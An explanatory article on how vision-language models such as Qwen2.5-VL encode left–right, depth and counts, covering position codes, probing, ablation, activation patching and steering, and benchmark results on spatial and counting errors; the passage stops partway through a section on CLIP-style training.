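# How vision-language models represent spatial relations and counts internally

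## How a vision-language model processes an image, and how its internal states are tested

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Most open models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A small module called the connector converts these vectors into ones that the language model accepts. The language model then continues the text one word or word fragment at a time. If a user shows the model a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate, it has to turn the layout of the pixels into the word "left" when asked where the cup is, and into a number when asked how many cups there are. Researchers study how it does this by reading, removing and exchanging the vectors that pass from stage to stage.

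### From pixels to an answer

Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a mid-sized open model, is given a photograph 448 pixels wide and 336 high, with a cup on the left and a plate on the right, and is asked, "Is the cup to the left or to the right of the plate?" The cup is the subject of this question and the plate is its reference object. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes the model's design in detail.

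The encoder first cuts the photograph into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the type of encoder that nearly all these models use. In its notation, an image of height H and width W with patches of side P gives N = HW/P² patches. For this photograph N is 768, in 24 rows of 32. Each patch holds 588 colour values, and a learned matrix turns them into a vector of 1,280 numbers.

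These 768 vectors then pass through 32 layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention step moves information between patches. From the vector of every patch, learned matrices compute a query q, a key k and a value v. Patch n then gives patch m the weight

weight(n, m) = softmax over m of (q_n · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of q and k, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Patch n receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Sixteen such computations, called heads, run side by side in every layer of this encoder. The other step is a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each patch's vector separately.

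Both steps add their output to the vector and overwrite nothing. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector h of a token after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ.

The running vector is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that, at any layer, equals the input vector plus everything earlier layers have added. A researcher can therefore stop the computation at a chosen layer and token and change the single vector there.

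To save computation, 28 of Qwen2.5-VL's 32 encoder layers restrict attention to windows of 8 by 8 patches, and the photograph is divided into twelve such windows. This matters for left and right because a patch on the cup and a patch on the plate, which are in different windows, can exchange information directly only in the four layers with full attention (the 8th, 16th, 24th and 32nd).

The connector takes the encoder's output and joins the four vectors from each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one vector of 5,120 numbers. Its two-layer network then converts each joined vector into an image token of 3,584 numbers. This turns the 768 patches into 192 image tokens, each representing a square of 28 by 28 pixels.

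The language model also represents each text token, or word fragment, as a vector of 3,584 numbers. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. The sequence therefore consists of some opening text, the 192 image tokens and the tokens of the question. It passes through 28 more layers, which are built much like the encoder's except that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In the encoder, information can flow in both directions between two patches. Because the image comes before the question here, nothing in the question can alter the states of the image tokens. The word "cup" in the question can get information from the image only through attention.

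The model uses the final layer's vector at the last token of the prompt to compute a score, or logit, for each of the about 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If the model has the spatial relation right, "left" has the highest probability. The model appends that token to the sequence and runs again to produce the next one.

Other open models vary this design. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL keeps the two-by-two merging but starts from a different pretrained encoder, SigLIP-2. LLaVA-1.5, an older model whose internals researchers still often study, is simpler. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes it as directly connecting CLIP ViT-L/14, an encoder trained to match images with captions, to a language model.

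### Why an encoder needs a position code

The attention formula does not include a patch's position. The weight between two patches depends on q and k, which depend on the patches' contents. Shuffling the photograph's 768 patches before feeding them to an encoder with ordinary full attention and no position code would not change any patch's final vector, because each patch would still attend to the same set of patches with the same weights. Only the order of the output vectors would change. The encoder therefore could not distinguish a photograph with the cup on the left from one with the same patches rearranged to put the cup on the right.

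The encoder therefore needs a signal that marks each patch's row and column. Two designs are in common use, and some models combine them.

The older design is a learned absolute embedding. For every slot i in the grid the model holds a vector e_i, which it learns in training, and adds it to the vector x_i of whatever patch sits there:

x′_i = x_i + e_i.

A patch showing a cup's handle gets a position vector, say the one for row 12 and column 6, which stays in its residual stream, mixed with information about the patch's content. Dosovitskiy and colleagues number the positions in a single sequence and start with vectors that contain no information about the two-dimensional layout. The encoder has to learn from images that position 33 is directly below position 1 in a grid 32 patches wide.

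The rotary embedding (RoPE) adds nothing to the patch vectors. It acts inside the attention step, on queries and keys. It treats each query as a set of number pairs, regards every pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point about the origin by an angle proportional to the patch's position. It does the same with the keys. If R_m is the rotation for position m, then

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k),

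as Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Distance*, write it. The reason is elementary. A dot product depends on the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, and turning both by the same extra amount changes neither. Only the difference between the two positions survives.

Text has one dimension and images have two. The usual extension, which Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, call axial, divides the pairs between the axes: half of them turn with the column x, the other half with the row y. For a query at (x_n, y_n) and a key at (x_m, y_m), the score is then a sum over pairs t,

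score = Σ_t q_t · R(θ_t (x_m − x_n)) k_t + Σ_t q′_t · R(θ_t (y_m − y_n)) k′_t,

where the unprimed pairs belong to the columns, the primed ones to the rows, R(a) is a rotation by the angle a, and θ_t is the speed at which pair t turns.

For example, suppose an image shows a cup and a plate, and one pair of coordinates rotates by 30° per image column. Before rotation, the plate's patch has the query (1, 0) and the cup's patch has the key (0, 1).

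| Arrangement | Plate's column | Cup's column | Rotated query | Rotated key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup five columns left of the plate | 7 | 2 | (−0.87, −0.50) | (−0.87, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| Both moved three columns to the right | 10 | 5 | (0.50, −0.87) | (−0.50, −0.87) | 0.50 |
| Cup and plate exchanged | 2 | 7 | (0.50, 0.87) | (0.50, −0.87) | −0.50 |

Moving both objects by the same amount changes every rotated vector but not the score. Swapping them reverses the score's sign, so this head can treat "cup to my left" differently from "cup to my right". The row pairs contribute a constant as long as both objects are in the same row.

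One pair isn't enough to distinguish every arrangement. With the cup seven columns to the left of the plate, the same calculation gives −0.50, as it did for the exchanged arrangement, because the rotation has passed a half-turn. Real heads use many pairs that rotate at different speeds, which avoids this ambiguity. In Heo and colleagues' scheme, the fastest pair rotates by one radian (about 57°) per column and the slowest by roughly a hundredth of that.

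Axial rotation handles diagonals poorly because each pair turns with only one coordinate. *A Circular Argument* (2025) shows the grid-like attention patterns that result. Heo and colleagues proposed a mixed version in which every pair turns by θ^x·x + θ^y·y, and the model learns both speeds in training.

A learned absolute position vector is part of a patch's state from the start, whereas a rotary code never enters the state directly, because it is applied to queries and keys but not to the values that attention passes on. In a rotary encoder, a patch's state can therefore encode its location only through information gathered from other patches. For instance, a patch at the left edge gathers different information because it has no neighbours to its left.

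Models also use different position codes. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5-VL uses a rotary code, InternVL3 (another open series) uses a learned absolute one, and Qwen3-VL uses both. They also point to two other ways direction could reach the answer. The content of the patches could carry it, since a cup's handle points one way or the other whatever the position code. The language model could also supply it, because it orders the image tokens and gives them its own position numbers. The Qwen models do this with a three-part rotary scheme called M-RoPE.

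### Probes: reading a property from a state

A researcher who opens the model at layer 15 and looks at the word "cup" finds 3,584 unlabelled numbers. To learn whether they contain the cup's location, the researcher can train a probe. This is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, of the form

ŷ = Wh + b,

where h is the vector, ŷ the predicted label, and W and b are fitted to examples. In the running example one would collect the vector at "cup" for a thousand photographs, half with the cup on the left, fit W and b on most of them, and test the result on the rest. If the probe gets the held-out photographs right, the vector carries the property in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

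A high probe score should be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual ones, including a probe on the same network with random weights. This baseline is a natural one for position because a network with a learned absolute position embedding adds a different vector to every slot even before training, so a probe may well recover the slot from an untrained network.

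A probe can also score well by memorising labels rather than by detecting a property the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with a control task. It keeps the same vectors but assigns each object word a random label, so every cup might be "left" and every fork "right" wherever they lie. A probe can reproduce these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, its result shows little beyond its capacity to memorise. Linear probes tend to be more selective than probes with hidden layers, which is a good reason to prefer them. However, a linear probe can miss a property that the model encodes nonlinearly, so its failure doesn't prove the property is absent.

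Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. The researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, on a different objective, and without using the model's own answer. Later layers take information from the residual stream through their own query, key, value and MLP matrices. If these matrices map the direction that encodes a location to nearly zero, a probe can still decode the location from the stream, but the location has little or no effect on the model's output. This can be expected with a vector that the encoder adds to every patch at the start, because no later layer has to remove it. Testing whether the model uses a state therefore requires changing that state and checking whether the output changes.

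### Ablation: taking something out

The crudest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a state with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, and checks whether the answer changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is ablated. For example, the image tokens over a cup are necessary for the answer "left" if the model stops giving that answer without them.

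But removing whole tokens also removes the cup's colour, shape and identity, and a model that can't detect the cup can't report its position either. A finer method removes one property. If the unit vector u is the direction along which a probe separates left from right, the researcher replaces the vector h with h − (h · u)u, which removes only the component along u.

Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this into a procedure with a control that any such experiment needs. Any change to a vector can hurt performance, so they also delete random directions and compare the results. If the random deletion does as much damage as the targeted one, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four checks: the property must be present, removing it must lower performance,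 the drop must be larger than after a random deletion of the same size, and giving the property back explicitly should restore most of the lost performance.

An ablation that has no effect is hard to interpret. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components, which do nothing while the main component works and take over when it fails. If the model stores a location twice, each copy will look unnecessary when the researcher removes only that copy.

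### Activation patching: exchanging states between two photographs

Ablation destroys information, while activation patching swaps it for different information of the same kind. Papers also call the technique an interchange intervention. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect. Let photograph A show the cup left of the plate and photograph B the same two objects with their places exchanged, and let the question stay the same. The researcher runs the model on B and saves its internal states. Then the model runs on A, except that at one layer and one token the saved state from B replaces the state that A produced. The rest of the computation continues as usual. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, write the result as

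ŷ = f(x; h_ℓ ← h_ℓ(x′)),

with x for the original input and x′ for the other one, and measure success by the probability that the model then gives to the answer they are aiming for. If the answer to A turns from "left" to "right", the exchanged state carried something on which the answer depends. Repeating this over all layers and tokens gives a map of where the relevant information sits.

The map shows only what differs between the two inputs. Both photographs contain a cup, so the exchange can't reveal which parts of the model recognise cups. If B is a mirror image of A, the background and the direction of the cup's handle change along with the positions, and the patch transfers those too. Another option is to keep the photograph and reverse the question to "Is the plate to the left or to the right of the cup?" The answer flips again, but the patch now locates where the model represents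 the roles of the two nouns, since the layout of the picture is the same in both runs.

A flipped answer can also come from a state that holds nothing spatial. Near the end of the network, the last token already contains the answer word, so transferring its state transfers the word. Cui, Prakash and colleagues designed a test that distinguishes the two cases. Their original image has three coloured squares in a row, the question asks for the colour of the leftmost, and the answer is red. The other image has different colours, and the answer to its question is black, the colour of its third square. The state from the second run is then patched into the first. If the model answers blue, the colour of the third square in the original image, the state carried "third in the row", whereas an answer of black means it carried the finished answer.

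The direction of copying also matters. A is the clean run, because its answer "left" is the one we want to explain, and B is the corrupted run. Copying a state from B into A tests whether the clean state was necessary, by checking whether the model stops answering "left". Copying from A into B tests whether the state is sufficient, by checking whether the model answers "left" even though everything else still comes from B's photograph. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and two imaginary circuits show why.

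Suppose the model outputs "left" only when one state marks the cup as in the left half and another marks the plate as in the right half. Corrupting either state changes the answer, so each is necessary. Restoring only one of them in the corrupted run doesn't bring "left" back, because the other is still wrong, so neither is sufficient. Now suppose the cup's location is stored both in the image tokens over the cup and in the background tokens around it, and either copy is enough. Restoring one copy in the corrupted run brings "left" back, but corrupting only one copy doesn't change the answer. A researcher who tested only for necessity would conclude that neither group of tokens matters.

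Sufficiency is also limited evidence of where the model computes a relation. A late state has already received the output of everything before it, so restoring it can bring back the answer even if the model worked out the relation elsewhere, many layers earlier.

Most experiments on left and right allow only two answers, so a patch that merely disrupts the computation will also change some answers from "left" to "right", either by chance or because the model defaults to "right" when it lacks information. Cui, Yang and colleagues, who rearrange position codes instead of copying hidden states, therefore compare their mirrored code with other rearrangements of the same code. Where a task has four options, they also check whether the changed answers go to the opposite side or spread across the other options. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states as a control,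 and lists reasons why a well-designed patch may fail: the new state may not fit its surroundings, the model may have redundant circuits, or the information may be spread over many vectors. Any result is established only for the kind of input tested, so a patch that works on an image of two objects against a plain background may not work on one of a crowded kitchen table.

### Steering: pushing a state in a chosen direction

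Steering needs no second run at the time of the test. The researcher adds a fixed vector v to a state, with a strength α:

h becomes h + αv.

For the cup, v could be the average state at the word "cup" over many photographs with the cup on the right, minus the average over photographs with the cup on the left. If adding v at that word changes the answer from "left" to "right", and subtracting it changes the answer from "right" to "left", this direction affects the output. The method assumes that the model stores the property roughly as a direction in the space of vectors. Barez and colleagues treat that assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and cite several counterexamples.

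A successful push proves that the direction can change the answer, but not that the model relies on it when nobody interferes. A large α may carry the state well outside the range that any real photograph would produce, where the later layers may behave very differently than usual. If the vector is added late enough, it could also simply raise the score of the word "right" for any question, without changing the cup's represented position. Random vectors of the same length are a reasonable check on the first problem, and unrelated questions on the second. A successful push also doesn't show that v is the model's only representation of the cup's position. Barez and colleagues caution that other, unidentified structures with the same causal role may exist.

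## Which spatial and counting questions models get wrong

A model can fail to locate a cup for non-spatial reasons, such as not recognising the plate beside it. It can also answer correctly without using the image, since cups are usually on tables rather than under them. The standard tests differ mainly in how well they rule out these two possibilities.

### The tests and what they hold constant

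What'sUp comes closest to a controlled experiment with real photographs. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) put a camera on a tripod and changed little between shots except the placement of the objects. In about half of the 820 photographs, an object such as a mug is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the rest, two objects stand on a black tabletop, one of them left of, right of, in front of or behind the other. The model picks one of four captions that differ only in the preposition. Every pair of objects appears in all four relations, so always choosing "on" for the mug and the table scores 25%, the same as guessing. A stricter score counts a pair as correct only when the model gets all four of its photographs right.

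The same researchers built COCO-spatial (2,687 images) and GQA-spatial (1,451) from existing collections of everyday photographs. Each object in the question covers at least 3% of the image, which makes it fairly easy to find. A cup can be both above and to the left of a plate, so the model chooses between two captions that can't both be true, such as "left of" and "right of". The scenes are more varied than in What'sUp, but the researchers couldn't rearrange the objects, and ordinary scenes tend to have typical arrangements that a model can learn from text.

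In VSR (Visual Spatial Reasoning), the model judges whether a sentence about a photograph is true. The broader CV-Bench has 2,638 multiple-choice questions derived from older vision datasets, according to *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026). One part covers two-dimensional relations and counting. The other covers depth, with questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera or to a third object. For counting alone, researchers often use TallyQA, which includes questions that need some reasoning ("How many dogs are eating?"), and CountBenchQA, where the answers go up to ten.

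### The 2023 scores, and what web captions contain

Kamath and colleagues tested 18 models, and all did badly. A version of BLIP fine-tuned on VQAv2, a general question-answering benchmark, came near human performance on that benchmark but averaged 56.0% on the three new tests. Guessing would have given 41.7%, and human experts scored 98.8% on samples of 100 items from each test. On What'sUp alone, this BLIP model scored 47.8%, the best of the 18, and CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 26.1%, about one point above chance. Most of these models rate how well a caption matches an image and don't write answers, so their scores don't carry over directly to a model like Qwen2.5-VL.

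To find a cause, Kamath and colleagues searched LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images used to train CLIP-type models. Common spatial prepositions occurred in only about 0.2% of the captions. People who write captions rarely mention what is obvious, and they are more likely to write "a cluttered kitchen" than to say which side of the knife the fork is on. When "left" does occur, it may mean the viewer's left or the left of a person in the picture. "In front of" may mean nearer to the camera or ahead of someone facing another way. Other captions, such as one that places a house above water, describe relations so predictable that a model can learn them from the words alone.

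This is a plausible reason why the models learned so little about space, but supplying the missing data didn't fix them. Results didn't improve dramatically when the researchers fine-tuned models on captions that contained prepositions, on training sets built like their own tests, or on captions with the preposition switched.

### Simple left–right questions in 2026

Good small models now answer the simplest of these questions almost perfectly. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 99% and 100% on What'sUp for left–right, on–under and front–behind. The comparison with 2023 isn't exact, because the model chose between two opposites instead of four captions, but that difference is far too small to explain the improvement.

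Other small models are much weaker. *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters with a LLaVA-1.5 baseline. Qwen2.5-VL scored 89% on VSR, 75% on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, 80% on TallyQA and 89% on CountBenchQA, while the LLaVA-1.5 baseline scored 56%, 49%, 71% and 47%. VSR has only two possible answers, so 56% is little better than guessing. Studies of LLaVA-1.5's internals may therefore describe mechanisms in a model that can't do the task reliably. Even the best of the seven open models scored only 46% on TopViewRS, a test about indoor scenes seen from above.

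Harder scenes also lower left–right accuracy in models that do well on What'sUp. ViewSpatial-Bench has questions of the form "Where is X relative to Y from the camera's perspective?" When Liao and colleagues limited the answer choices to left and right, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 82% correctly, and the best of the fourteen models they tested reached 88%.

### Answers that don't depend on the picture

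The blank-image control replaces the picture with a grey rectangle of the same size and leaves the question unchanged. If accuracy falls to chance, the correct answers depended on the picture. If it doesn't change, the model may have been answering from the words. Liao and colleagues also tried a real but unrelated photograph, in case a plain rectangle affected the results because it is a strange input. Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are below, as balanced accuracy in per cent (the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers, so chance is 50).

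| Test and relation | Correct picture | Grey rectangle | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViewSpatial, left–right | 82.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| ViewSpatial, above–below | 69.8 | 70.3 | 68.6 |
| ViewSpatial, front–back | 31.6 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| What'sUp, left–right | 99 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| What'sUp, on–under | 99.5 | – | 47.6 |
| What'sUp, front–behind | 99.5 | 50 | 48.5 |
| 3DSRBench, height | 56.1 | 56.2 | 54.1 |
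| 3DSRBench, closer to the camera | 72.8 | 56.6 | 49.4 |

The model clearly uses the picture to answer left–right questions, but it doesn't use it for above–below questions on ViewSpatial, which it answers equally well without the picture. It gets about 99% of these above–below questions right when the correct answer is "above", but only 40% when the correct answer is "below".

The default towards "above" that Liao and colleagues describe can't fully explain this. A model that always answered "above" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, but this one still scores 70% when a grey rectangle replaces the picture. It must be using something in the question, most likely the object names, because a ceiling lamp is above a bed in nearly every photograph. Object names don't help with the on–under questions in What'sUp, where the same mug appears both on and under the same table, and the model does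 use the picture there. So it can recognise vertical relations in a simple scene, but on ViewSpatial it either can't or doesn't do so.

The pattern recurs in other models, though less uniformly than the paper's summary suggests. Three of the fourteen score about 50% even on left–right questions. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 94.6% on above–below questions, but Liao and colleagues still classify it as relying on priors because removing the picture makes little difference. If the words alone are enough to answer nearly all of these questions, though, removing the picture can't show whether the model could also have answered by looking at it.

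Probing and steering can mislead in the same way. A probe read "above" or "below" from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal states with 94% accuracy, better than for left and right. Amplifying the corresponding direction raised the model's plain accuracy from 59% to 79%. The gain was nearly the same when a grey rectangle replaced the image (19 points instead of 21), so it is weak evidence that the model had visual knowledge it failed to use. Other spatial directions do depend on the image. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), patching a spatial direction had an effect of 0.156 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.168 in LLaVA. With a blank canvas, the effect stayed within about 0.04 of zero, although the sample was small.

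### Front and back, and other people's left

On ViewSpatial's front–back questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores well below chance with the picture and close to chance without it, so something in the picture leads it to the wrong answer. Nine of the fourteen models score between 22% and 46% on these questions, and within the InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL series the larger models do worse.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the models detect depth correctly but then apply it with the wrong sign, perhaps because of a conflict over what "front" means from the camera's perspective. Changing the options to "closer" and "farther" didn't help, which they take as evidence that wording isn't the problem. But the same pattern would appear if the benchmark's labels followed the opposite convention from the models'. Renaming the options wouldn't fix that mismatch, and better models would score lower. The correct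 depth answers on What'sUp and 3DSRBench fit both explanations, so the ViewSpatial scores are weak evidence that models perceive depth backwards.

The meaning of direction words also depends on whose viewpoint is used. If a woman faces the camera and holds a cup in her left hand, the cup is towards the right of the picture. Kamath and colleagues used the viewer's perspective throughout their tests, but a user's question may not specify a perspective. Cui, Yang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that models then default to the camera's viewpoint. This default matches the intended reading in What'sUp, but it gives the wrong answer if somebody asks what is on the woman's left. Min and colleagues cite another benchmark, COMFORT, on which models often fail to apply a frame of reference consistently.

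### Higher in the picture, farther away

Depth questions allow a shortcut even when the model does look. Suppose a camera stands at height H above a flat floor and looks straight ahead, with a focal length of f pixels. A point on the floor at distance Z then appears

v = fH / Z

pixels below the horizon. With H = 1.5 metres and f = 1,000, a cup on the floor three metres away appears 500 pixels below the horizon, and one six metres away only 250. The farther cup is higher in the picture. The rule fails when the objects don't share a floor. Of two lamps hanging above the camera, for instance, the nearer one appears higher.

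Min and colleagues sorted the depth questions in two benchmarks by whether this rule gives the right answer. The rule is right for 81% of the questions in EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of indoor scenes, and wrong for 11%. In CV-Bench the figures are 61% and 11%, and in the remaining questions the two objects are at nearly the same height. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 54.7% of the EmbSpatial-Bench questions correctly when the rule held and 32.6% when it failed. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B dropped from 73.3% to 41.7% on EmbSpatial-Bench, but only from 98.1% to 90.8% on CV-Bench.

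Photographs in which the farther object is lower may be harder for other reasons, so Min and colleagues also rendered a corridor, SpatialTunnel, in which objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. They kept two objects at fixed distances and moved each through 16 positions around the corridor, which changes their height in the picture but not which is farther away. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. For Qwen3-VL-235B, the averages were 0.95 and 0.88. GPT-5.2 in its default setting was right 67% of the time when the farther object was higher and 55% when it was lower. With reasoning switched on, it reached 95% overall and the difference shrank to about six points. Small models therefore rely heavily on height, and stronger ones much less. Experiments on the encoder's position code suggest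 that in Qwen2.5-VL-7B this reliance depends on the code for rows.

More spatial training data helps some models and not others. Min and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on up to two million spatial examples. On the CV-Bench questions where the rule fails, NVILA-Lite-2B's accuracy rose from 40% to 94%. On the corresponding EmbSpatial questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell from 33% to 24%, though it improved on the questions where the rule holds. According to the paper's abstract, the bias grows with more data, but on EmbSpatial it grew only for the Qwen model. For the other two models, the gap between the two kinds of question was slightly smaller after two million examples than at the start.

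### Comparing sizes across depth

Current commercial models still make errors when they compare objects at different distances. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) rendered scenes of coloured blocks, balls and cones on flat ground. In one image, a pink cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap between two other objects is only 60 pixels wide, because the cube is nearer to the camera. In the scene itself, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube would fit through. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it wouldn't.

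The test contains true-or-false statements about five relations: closer, taller, touching, between, and fitting through a gap. For each relation Dan chose scenes so that a simple visual cue, such as width in pixels, is right for exactly half of the statements. The shortcut gap is

gap = accuracy when the cue is right − accuracy when the cue is wrong.

A model that judged by the cue alone would have an accuracy of 50% and a gap of 100 points. The CueClash figures below come from scenes of medium difficulty, with the commercial models at low reasoning effort. Dan doesn't interpret the gaps of the two small models, which fail at these relations more generally.

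| Model | CueClash accuracy (%) | Shortcut gap (points) | CV-Bench, closer to the camera (%) | CV-Bench, closer to a third object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 21.3 | 98.2 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 35.0 | 95.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7 | 24.7 | 95.7 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.8 | – | 95.8 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.3 | – | 94.3 | 90.8 |

On CV-Bench, Qwen3-VL-4B matches GPT-5.5 at judging which object in a photograph is closer to the camera, but it scores 17 points lower than GPT-5.5 on CueClash. A high score on CV-Bench therefore doesn't mean that a model can recover the layout of a scene.

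Part of the shortcut gap has other causes. In every misleading "touching" item, a third object hides the point of contact, and many misleading "between" items are close to the threshold. Without these two relations, the three gaps are about 12, 27 and 21 points. The shortcut's effect is clearest in questions about fitting through a gap. GPT-5.5 answered only 33% of the misleading ones correctly, which is below chance, and 57% with high reasoning effort.

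Dan also gave the models the objects' ground coordinates as text, together with an exact definition of each relation. The three commercial models then answered 99% to 100% correctly, so they can make the comparison but fail to get the layout from the picture. The two small Qwen models scored only 53% and 54% with the same text, so even a perfect view of the layout wouldn't be enough for them on these relations. This limits what experiments on the internals of small models can reveal about the errors of large ones.

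In 88 of the 600 CV-Bench questions about distance from the camera, the object lower in the photograph is the farther one. These 88 questions account for 60% to 82% of the commercial models' errors. Height alone can't be the cause, however, because the same models got 15 or 16 out of 16 right when Dan put rendered objects on pedestals to make their height misleading.

### Counts

Counting gets harder as the number of objects grows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) report that models in earlier studies counted better when there were fewer than ten objects and when the objects were well separated. Their own experiments show that models can get even very small counts wrong when the correct number is unusual.

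"Vision Language Models are Biased" tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on edited pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the edited ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. For birds with three legs, accuracy was 1%.

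Several further results point to prior knowledge as the cause. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, and writing the brand or animal's name into the picture lowered it by two to six. But memorised facts can't be the only source of error. Vo and colleagues also made new grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern except in one cell, and the models often gave the number the pattern predicts for that cell. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40%, then fell as reasoning got longer still. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

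### What could cause these errors

If a model answers "right" when the cup is to the left of the plate, the encoder may never have recorded where the cup is. In that case, even a good probe should fail to find the cup's location in the encoder's output. Alternatively, the encoder may have recorded the location and the model lost it in the connector or later layers. A probe should then find the location in the encoder's output but not after the point where it was lost. Counting can fail in the same two ways, and the model can also make a mistake when adding up the objects it has located.

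The location may also reach the language model but have little effect on the answer. Dan found that in Qwen3-VL-4B, a linear probe on the states of the image tokens accounts for 93% of the variation in the objects' depth. When the same model draws the scene from above, its maps keep only a quarter of the true ratio of depth to width. The language model may be receiving the information in the picture without having worked out a layout from it. The probe learned from the true positions, and a probe of the same kind reaches 87% from exact pixel measurements alone, so the 93% result doesn't prove that the model knows the layout and ignores it.

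A model may also represent both locations but attach them to the wrong objects. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that in most of the remaining errors in their tests, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. For example, it would answer "left" both for the cup relative to the plate and for the plate relative to the cup. The model may represent the relation but not which object is on which side, or it may have no usable location and default to "left". Activation patching can help separate these cases. Swapping the states of the cup and the plate should change the answer if it depends on locations carried by those states, and should make no difference if the answer is only a default.

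## What image encoders trained to match captions know about left and right

Most of the models that did badly in Kamath and colleagues' tests rate how well a caption fits an image, as CLIP does. Current vision-language models typically take their image encoder from a model of this kind, according to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026). It therefore matters whether a wrong rating means that the encoder has lost the cup's location, or only that the rating doesn't depend on it.

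### Contrastive training

A CLIP-type model has two encoders. The image encoder produces patch vectors and pools them into a single vector, for instance by averaging them or by using an extra "class" token that attends to every patch. The text encoder turns a caption into one vector of the same length. The model scores an image and a caption by the cosine similarity of their vectors.

Training uses batches of N images and their N captions. If s_ij is the score of image i with caption j, the loss for image i is

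L_i = −log( exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ),

where τ is a learned scale. The same loss also runs from captions to images, and training lowers the average of the two. SigLIP, a successor, judges every image–caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, but its mismatches come from the batch as well.

Training a model to match captions rewards it for learning direction only when a batch contains the same objects in opposite arrangements, and random batches of web images almost never contain such a pair. If a batch has one photograph of a cup left of a plate and the rest show dogs, buses and beaches, the model can bring the loss for that photograph close to zero just by recognising a cup and a plate. If the batch also has a photograph captioned "a plate left of a cup", a model that ignores direction gives both captions the same score. The correct caption then gets at most half the probability,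 so the loss can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69.

Hoehing, Rushe and Ventresque (2023) made this argument early, in *What's left can't be right*. They found that only about one in 500 captions in COCO, a standard captioned photo collection, contains "left" or "right". In CLIP ViT-B/32, the embeddings of "X to the left of Y" and "X to the right of Y" have an average cosine similarity of 0.989, compared with 0.790 for two random nouns. Across four CLIP models of increasing size, accuracy at naming objects rose from 63% to 78%, but left–right accuracy on the Visual Genome Relations benchmark stayed at 50%.

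They then fine-tuned CLIP on artificial scenes in which two pasted objects swap places, with both versions in the same batch. Left–right accuracy on real photographs rose from 49% to 56–57%, a small gain, but more than any of the comparison models achieved.

### A model small enough to take apart

*Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) describes a setting in which contrastive training does teach left and right. Each image is a row of ten cells, one or two of which hold an object, represented by a number for its category. A two-object image has a caption such as "17 is on the left of 19". Both encoders are small transformers with learned absolute position embeddings. Five categories appear only in single-object images during training, and the main test uses pairs of these. The model must pick the correct caption from all those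 in the data, so a model that finds the right two objects but guesses their order scores about 50%.

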